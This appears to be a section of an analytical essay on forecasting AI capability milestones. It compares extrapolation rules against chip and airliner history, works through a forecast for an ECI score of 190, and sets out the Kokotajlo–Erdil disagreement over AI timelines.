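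## What the cases share and how to forecast from few releases

If METR is right that the pace of progress at Anthropic roughly doubled, forecasts that extend older AI trends will give dates that are too late for the next thresholds. Forecasters of chips and airliners also erred by extending old trends, but their dates were usually too early. The table compares typical forecasts from each series with what happened.

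| What the forecast was for | Observations | Rule | Forecast | Outcome | Main cause of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 intervals | Trend | November 2028 | August 2025 | Noise that looked like a pattern |
| GPT-5 | 3 intervals | Mean | October 2024 | August 2025 | Definition (o1 came out in September 2024) |
| GPT-6 | 4 intervals | Persistence | January 2028 | September 2026 | Noise or a regime change |
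| A frontier release every day | 4 yearly averages | Trend | 2029 | Not yet due | – |
| ECI score of 150 | 5 records to June 2024 | Trend | Early 2031 | August 2025 | Regime change |
| Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | Models since 2019 | Trend | 136 minutes | 289 minutes | Probably a regime change |
| Components per chip in 1975 | 5 points | Trend | 65,000 | 32,000 | Noise |
| Intel clock speed in about 2007 | Over 20 years | Trend | Nearly 20 GHz | About 4 GHz | Regime change |
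| Intel's 10 nm process | 4 intervals | Two-year | October 2016 | August 2019 | Regime change |
| Intel's next process after 10 nm | 5 intervals | Two-year | August 2021 | November 2021 or December 2023 | Definition (Intel 7 or Intel 4) |
| Air speed record in 1976 | Records of 1955–65 | Trend | 3,500 mph | 2,193 mph | Regime change |
| Boeing 767 | 3 intervals | Mean | Autumn 1973 | September 1982 | Regime change |
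| Boeing 777 | 4 intervals | Persistence | April 1995 | June 1995 | Almost no miss |
| Costs of 53 technologies | 5 yearly changes | Trend | 6,391 forecasts | Errors about 1.4 times the expected size | Mostly noise |

The size of the error has little to do with the number of observations. Clock speed had been rising for more than twenty years when it stalled, while Moore had five data points and was off by only a factor of two.

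Simple rules worked for Intel's processes up to 14 nm, the Boeing 777, Moore's first forecast and most of the technology costs. In these cases the makers were repeating a kind of step they already knew how to take, and customers would still pay for it. Most of the successful launch forecasts also looked only one generation ahead. Moore looked ten years ahead, but he had checked that 65,000 components would fit on a chip.

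These conditions are easier to recognise in hindsight. In 2014 Intel seemed to meet all of them, because its problems with multiple patterning had barely affected its launch dates.

### How often the pattern breaks

The Intel and Boeing series give a rough idea of how often a regime changes. Intel's seven intervals allow six comparisons between consecutive intervals, and Boeing's six allow five. If a break means that the interval roughly doubles or halves and then stays near its new length, Intel had two breaks, when the interval went from 30 months to 58 and later from 52 to 25. Boeing had one, after the 747, which makes three breaks in 11 comparisons.

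Laplace's rule estimates the chance of another break as (b + 1)/(k + 2), where b is the number of breaks and k is the number of chances. It assumes every break rate was equally likely before seeing any data, which prevents a short record from giving an estimate of zero or one. Here it gives 4/13, or 31 percent per generation.

The chance of four generations without a break isn't simply (9/13)⁴, or 23 percent, because each unbroken generation would be evidence that breaks are rarer. The rule gives

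9/13 × 10/14 × 11/15 × 12/16 = 0.27

A pattern therefore has about a one-in-four chance of lasting through a four-generation forecast. The count of breaks is debatable. Intel's return to 25 months rests on a single interval so far, and leaving it out raises the chance of no break to 39 percent. Boeing's interval also halved once before the 747, but only for one generation, and counting that as a break lowers the chance to 18 percent.

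The choice of cases probably makes breaks look too common. Intel's 10 nm process and Boeing's long gap are well known because the pattern broke, and few people write about a supplier whose products kept arriving on time. Breaks worsened forecasts much less in Farmer and Lafond's wider sample. Some bias also runs the other way. The intervals cover only products that reached customers, so they omit Boeing's cancelled supersonic airliner. A smaller break, such as a lasting slowdown of a fifth, would also be missed because it would look like ordinary scatter.

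### Choices to make before and after fitting a line

A forecaster should define the threshold and the series before fitting anything. Otherwise it is easy to choose the benchmark or the number of releases that gives the date one expected. The forecaster should also specify which edition of a score counts, because scores are revised. Epoch AI added three points to GPT-6 Astra's ECI score and raised Claude Fable 5.1's from the 164 that Lee reported to the 166 in Mantell and Stewart (2026), *The Epoch Brief*. At 14 points a year, a three-point change equals about 11 weeks of progress.

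Capability on a stable scale is a better forecasting target than the arrival of a named product, because a company can change the name without changing the model. Even on a good scale, frequent releases can be mistaken for fast progress. When Epoch AI compared eight curves, it therefore repeated the test with a score filled in for every day between records, so that a burst of small updates would not count for more than one large one.

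Publishing results for several start dates and curve shapes shows readers how much these choices matter. For example, Epoch AI dates a 90 percent speed-up in the ECI to April 2024, but a 40 percent speed-up in METR's time horizons to October 2024. Fitting one line from one date hides this disagreement.

The range around a forecast should be a prediction interval that includes the error in the estimated trend. Forecasters often use the scatter of past points around the fitted line instead, and Farmer and Lafond cite several studies in which this made the range too narrow. Because the line was fitted to those past points, future points tend to fall farther from it.

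A range calculated from one trend is still valid only if the trend continues, so a forecaster should add some probability of a break in either direction. Most of the breaks in the older industries were slowdowns, but the clearest one in AI, around the arrival of reasoning models, was a speed-up.

An elaborate model is worth testing on past data against the persistence, mean and trend rules before anyone trusts it. If it can't beat them, its extra assumptions are not justified. The rules of the test need to be set in advance. Epoch AI chose six months as its main forecasting horizon before comparing the curves, which stopped it from picking the horizon at which a favoured curve did best.

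The forecast horizon also needs a limit, and a reasonable one is the length of the record. Beyond that, most of the uncertainty comes from the trend itself. The current AI trend began in September 2024 and is 26 months old at Fable 5.2's release, so the limit falls in early 2029.

Finally, forecasters should write down their forecasts and score them. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. When Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research revised his timelines after GPT-5, he noted that very fast progress might have produced an eight-hour time horizon on METR's tasks by then, and that this had not happened.

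One scored forecast is weak evidence of how well calibrated a forecaster is, but the evidence builds up fairly quickly. If a forecaster's "80 percent" ranges contain the outcome only half the time, the chance of getting at least eight out of ten independent forecasts right is about 5 percent.

### Damped trends and averaged forecasts

Forecasting researchers have tested two simple ways to make extrapolations less extreme. The first is to damp the trend, which means assuming each future step will be somewhat smaller than the last. In *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, Gardner and McKenzie (1985) tried this on 1,001 series, mostly from business and economics. Damping did well compared with other methods, particularly at long horizons, where an undamped straight line tends to go too far.

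Damping the trend would have improved the forecasts of GPT release dates. Using the square root of the growth factor instead of the full factor reduces the trend rule's average error for GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-6 from 756 days to 547. Damping the trend completely gives the persistence rule, which has an average error of 393 days.

Damping is riskier for capability trends. It would have made the mid-2024 forecasts worse, because they were already too low. A forecaster who damps an AI trend should have a reason to expect a slowdown, such as a chip shortage, not just a preference for caution.

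The evidence better supports averaging several forecasts as a default. Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, reviewed 30 comparisons and found that equal-weight averages had errors about 12.5 percent lower than the typical single forecast. In the M4 competition, which used 100,000 time series, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations.

The error of an averaged forecast is never larger than the average error of the forecasts in it, and it is often smaller because some of their mistakes cancel. Averaging the three rules' forecasts for GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-6 gives an average error of 453 days, compared with 519 for a rule picked at random. Persistence alone would have done better, but nobody could have known that beforehand. Averaging helps much less when all the forecasts share a mistake. In 1970, for example, all three rules put Boeing's next airliner far too early, and so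 did any average of them.

### When a public model will reach 190 on the ECI

A complete forecast that follows these practices could target the first public model whose first ECI result published by Epoch AI has a central score of at least 190. The scale must still fix Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The forecast starts from Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 on 9 November 2026.

| Input | Value | Basis |
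|---|---|---|
| Points still needed | 16 | 190 − 174 |
| Pace if nothing changes | 14 points a year | Epoch AI's trend since September 2024 |
| Typical scatter over one year | 4.6 points | Calculated from 13 record scores |
| Length of the record | 1.74 years | September 2024 to June 2026 |
| Faster pace | 28 points a year | Assumed |
| Slower pace | 7 points a year | Assumed |
| Chances of the same, faster and slower pace | 70, 20 and 10 percent | Assumed |

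At 14 points a year, 16 points take 1.14 years, which gives the end of December 2027. For the range, the calculation treats the best score as a random walk with drift, as Farmer and Lafond did with costs. After τ years the typical error is 4.6 × √(τ + τ²/1.74). The 13 records supply 12 steps and so 11 degrees of freedom, for which the 80 percent multiplier is 1.363. The limits of the range are the two values of τ at which

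14τ − 16 = ±1.363 × 4.6 × √(τ + τ²/1.74)

These are 0.70 and 2.11 years, or July 2027 and December 2028. Some of the scatter comes from errors in the scores rather than real changes in pace, so the range may be a little too wide. It still assumes no break.

The assumed slower pace is half the current one. It lies between the 6 points a year of models without reasoning and the 8 points a year that Epoch AI estimated for the period before April 2024. It also matches a rough estimate of the pace if companies stopped increasing their training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better algorithms alone would still add about 0.3 of its units a year (with a range of 0.1 to 0.5), or about 7 ECI points.

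The faster pace is twice the current one, in line with METR's estimate for Anthropic. The 30 percent chance of a break comes from the Intel and Boeing count, since the forecast covers roughly the time between GPT-5 and GPT-6. It is only a stand-in, because that count covers launch dates, not capability. Most of the 30 percent goes to the faster pace because of the evidence from Anthropic.

| Assumption | Central date | 80 percent range |
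|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | End of December 2027 | July 2027 to December 2028 |
| 28 points a year from now on | June 2027 | April to August 2027 |
| 7 points a year from now on | February 2029 | February 2028 to December 2030 |
| All three, weighted | Early December 2027 | Late May 2027 to March 2029 |

The second and third rows show the results if the assumed pace is exactly right. The last row, the forecast, allows for a break to either a faster or a slower pace. This moves the central date by only a few weeks because the chances of each partly offset each other.

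The starting point affects the forecast date about as much as a break in the trend does. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, point out that Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend but call its score "just one data point". If the extra points were luck and the next models return to the earlier trend, scores reach 190 between March and June 2028, depending on how much of the recent rise came from rescoring. The date is also later if gains shrink over time. If each year's gain is 10 percent smaller than the last, starting with the first year, scores reach 190 in late February 2028.

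By 9 May 2027, six months after the start, the best score should be about 181 at the current pace, 188 at the faster one and 177.5 at the slower one. A score of 187 would raise the chance of the faster pace from 20 percent to a little over half. A score of 177 would practically rule out the faster pace and raise the chance of the slower one from 10 percent to about 22 percent.

An earlier check would be much less reliable. In simulations, the Rosetta Stone paper's method could detect a doubling in pace within two to three months, but it raised an alarm 38 percent of the time when the pace had not changed. Even if the method never missed a real doubling, one alarm would raise a 20 percent chance of a doubling only to about 40 percent.

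### What could narrow the range

The best way to narrow this range before May is to use evidence other than the scores. Companies order chips and build data centres well before they train models with them, so their plans are evidence about 2027. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. They see some signs of a further slowdown, but these aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. A forecaster could reasonably conclude that a lack of chips is unlikely to cause a sudden halt in the next year.

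This evidence narrows the forecast less than one might hope because the link between compute and capability is so uncertain. The Rosetta Stone paper's central estimate is a sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score, but its estimates range from no fall to a 50-fold fall.

Known bottlenecks are a reason to expect a slowdown, but it is rarely possible to tell from them when it will happen. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep increasing the compute for reasoning training at the then-current rate for only another one to two years. That period is nearly over, and growth in the best ECI scores has not slowed. In a separate study of compute, power and data up to 2030, Epoch AI judged that companies could probably overcome each bottleneck it examined. A forecaster could keep the 10 percent chance of a slower pace for now and raise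 it if training budgets stop growing.

A direct measure of how much AI speeds up AI research would be the most valuable evidence, because it would help show whether the pace will keep rising. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that METR based its estimate for Anthropic on three months inside the company. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If a forecaster trusted this enough to put a 50 percent chance on the faster pace for public models and 40 percent on the current one, the central date for 190 would move from December 2027 to August 2027.

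The same data may have a less dramatic explanation. A November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have each sped up only once, by about a factor of two, OpenAI in 2024 with reasoning models and Anthropic in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic benefited later from the same kind of training. In that case its new pace could be steady, whereas a speed-up caused by AI helping with research should grow as the models improve.

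The chart of Anthropic's models in METR's assessment can also be read in more than one way. It shows a recent trend of 29 points a year on Anthropic's version of the index. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted it and found that a one-time jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits quite well. If so, extending the 29-point trend would give dates that are too early, because the jump would not repeat.

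Records of real work can also show whether a benchmark threshold means what people think it does. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated time horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a good reason not to treat the date a model scores 190 as the arrival of an AI that can do a researcher's job, though it wouldn't change the date itself.

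### Why Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree

Forecasters who know all this can still disagree widely. The AI Futures Project forecasts some of the earliest dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down a lot. They mean a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

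AI Futures Project's views changed quickly. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change. METR then published its assessment of Anthropic, and the group inferred from it that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given such a speedup less than a 4 percent chance by November.

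The group deserves credit for publishing a probability that could turn out badly, but the result shows that a detailed model can give too narrow a range. The group has not settled on what went wrong, and it now relies partly on several simpler extrapolations, whose dates run from July 2027 to mid-2028. The dates are close together, but nearly all the methods depend on recent evidence from Anthropic, so a mistake in that evidence would affect most of them. The group's main model, when restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives a median of February 2027. Adding an estimate of 1.2-fold for May makes the forecast later, so the forecast depends heavily on two estimates six months apart.

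Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. He and Kokotajlo discussed their disagreement in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. The gap between 2027 and 2040 exaggerates that disagreement, because the 2027 date is for a superhuman AI researcher, which is a lower bar than the automation of all work. Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives the same event more than 50 percent.

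Erdil and Kokotajlo both know when the models came out and how they scored. They disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which better AI models find better algorithms, which produce still better models, and so on for a long time without more chips or much more real-world data. Erdil thinks this has a 10 to 20 percent chance of happening in the next three years, because a fixed supply of chips and data could stop the cycle early. Kokotajlo thinks it is more likely than not, and expects that automated researchers would soon fix weaknesses such as AI's need for so much data.

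No series of release dates can settle this, because AI has never done all the research. Opinions may also depend on people's starting beliefs. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups stay far apart even when paid to find common ground, and suggests that these beliefs may be the reason.

Evidence could still bring Kokotajlo and Erdil closer together. To move from 20 to 50 percent, Erdil would need to see evidence four times as likely if Kokotajlo is right than if he is wrong, since that would shift the odds from 1:4 to 1:1. Some evidence should arrive next year, because Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Until then, a planner who trusts them equally could use the average of about 35 percent.

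### What wide ranges and short series are good for

Planners can use a range as wide as May 2027 to March 2029 because many decisions depend on the chance of an early arrival, not on the most likely date. Suppose a company needs safeguards in place before any public model reaches 190, and being caught without them would cost 20 times as much as preparing now. The forecast gives about a 10 percent chance that a model will reach 190 by the end of May 2027. The expected loss from waiting until then is twice the cost of preparing, so the company should start now, though it might have waited if it had seen only the central date of December 2027.

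A range that doesn't favour one action can still show which observations should prompt a new decision. Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers such as AI independently completing software projects that last several weeks, or AI doing more than half of AI research. They compare this to how military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also recommend conditional forecasts, such as how a date would change under a particular policy, because a bare probability doesn't show people what their own choices would achieve.

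Even a series this short is useful for forecasting. With a central estimate of 14 points a year, the 13 ECI records give an 80 percent range of about 9 to 19 for the underlying pace. The early 2024 pace of 3 points a year therefore looks very unlikely to have continued since.

A forecaster who ignores the series usually has to rely on expert judgement, which has its own problems. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. They recommend using statistical forecasts and expert opinion side by side. For AI, a forecaster could start with a broad range from experts and use the scores to narrow it, giving the scores less weight the further ahead the forecast goes.
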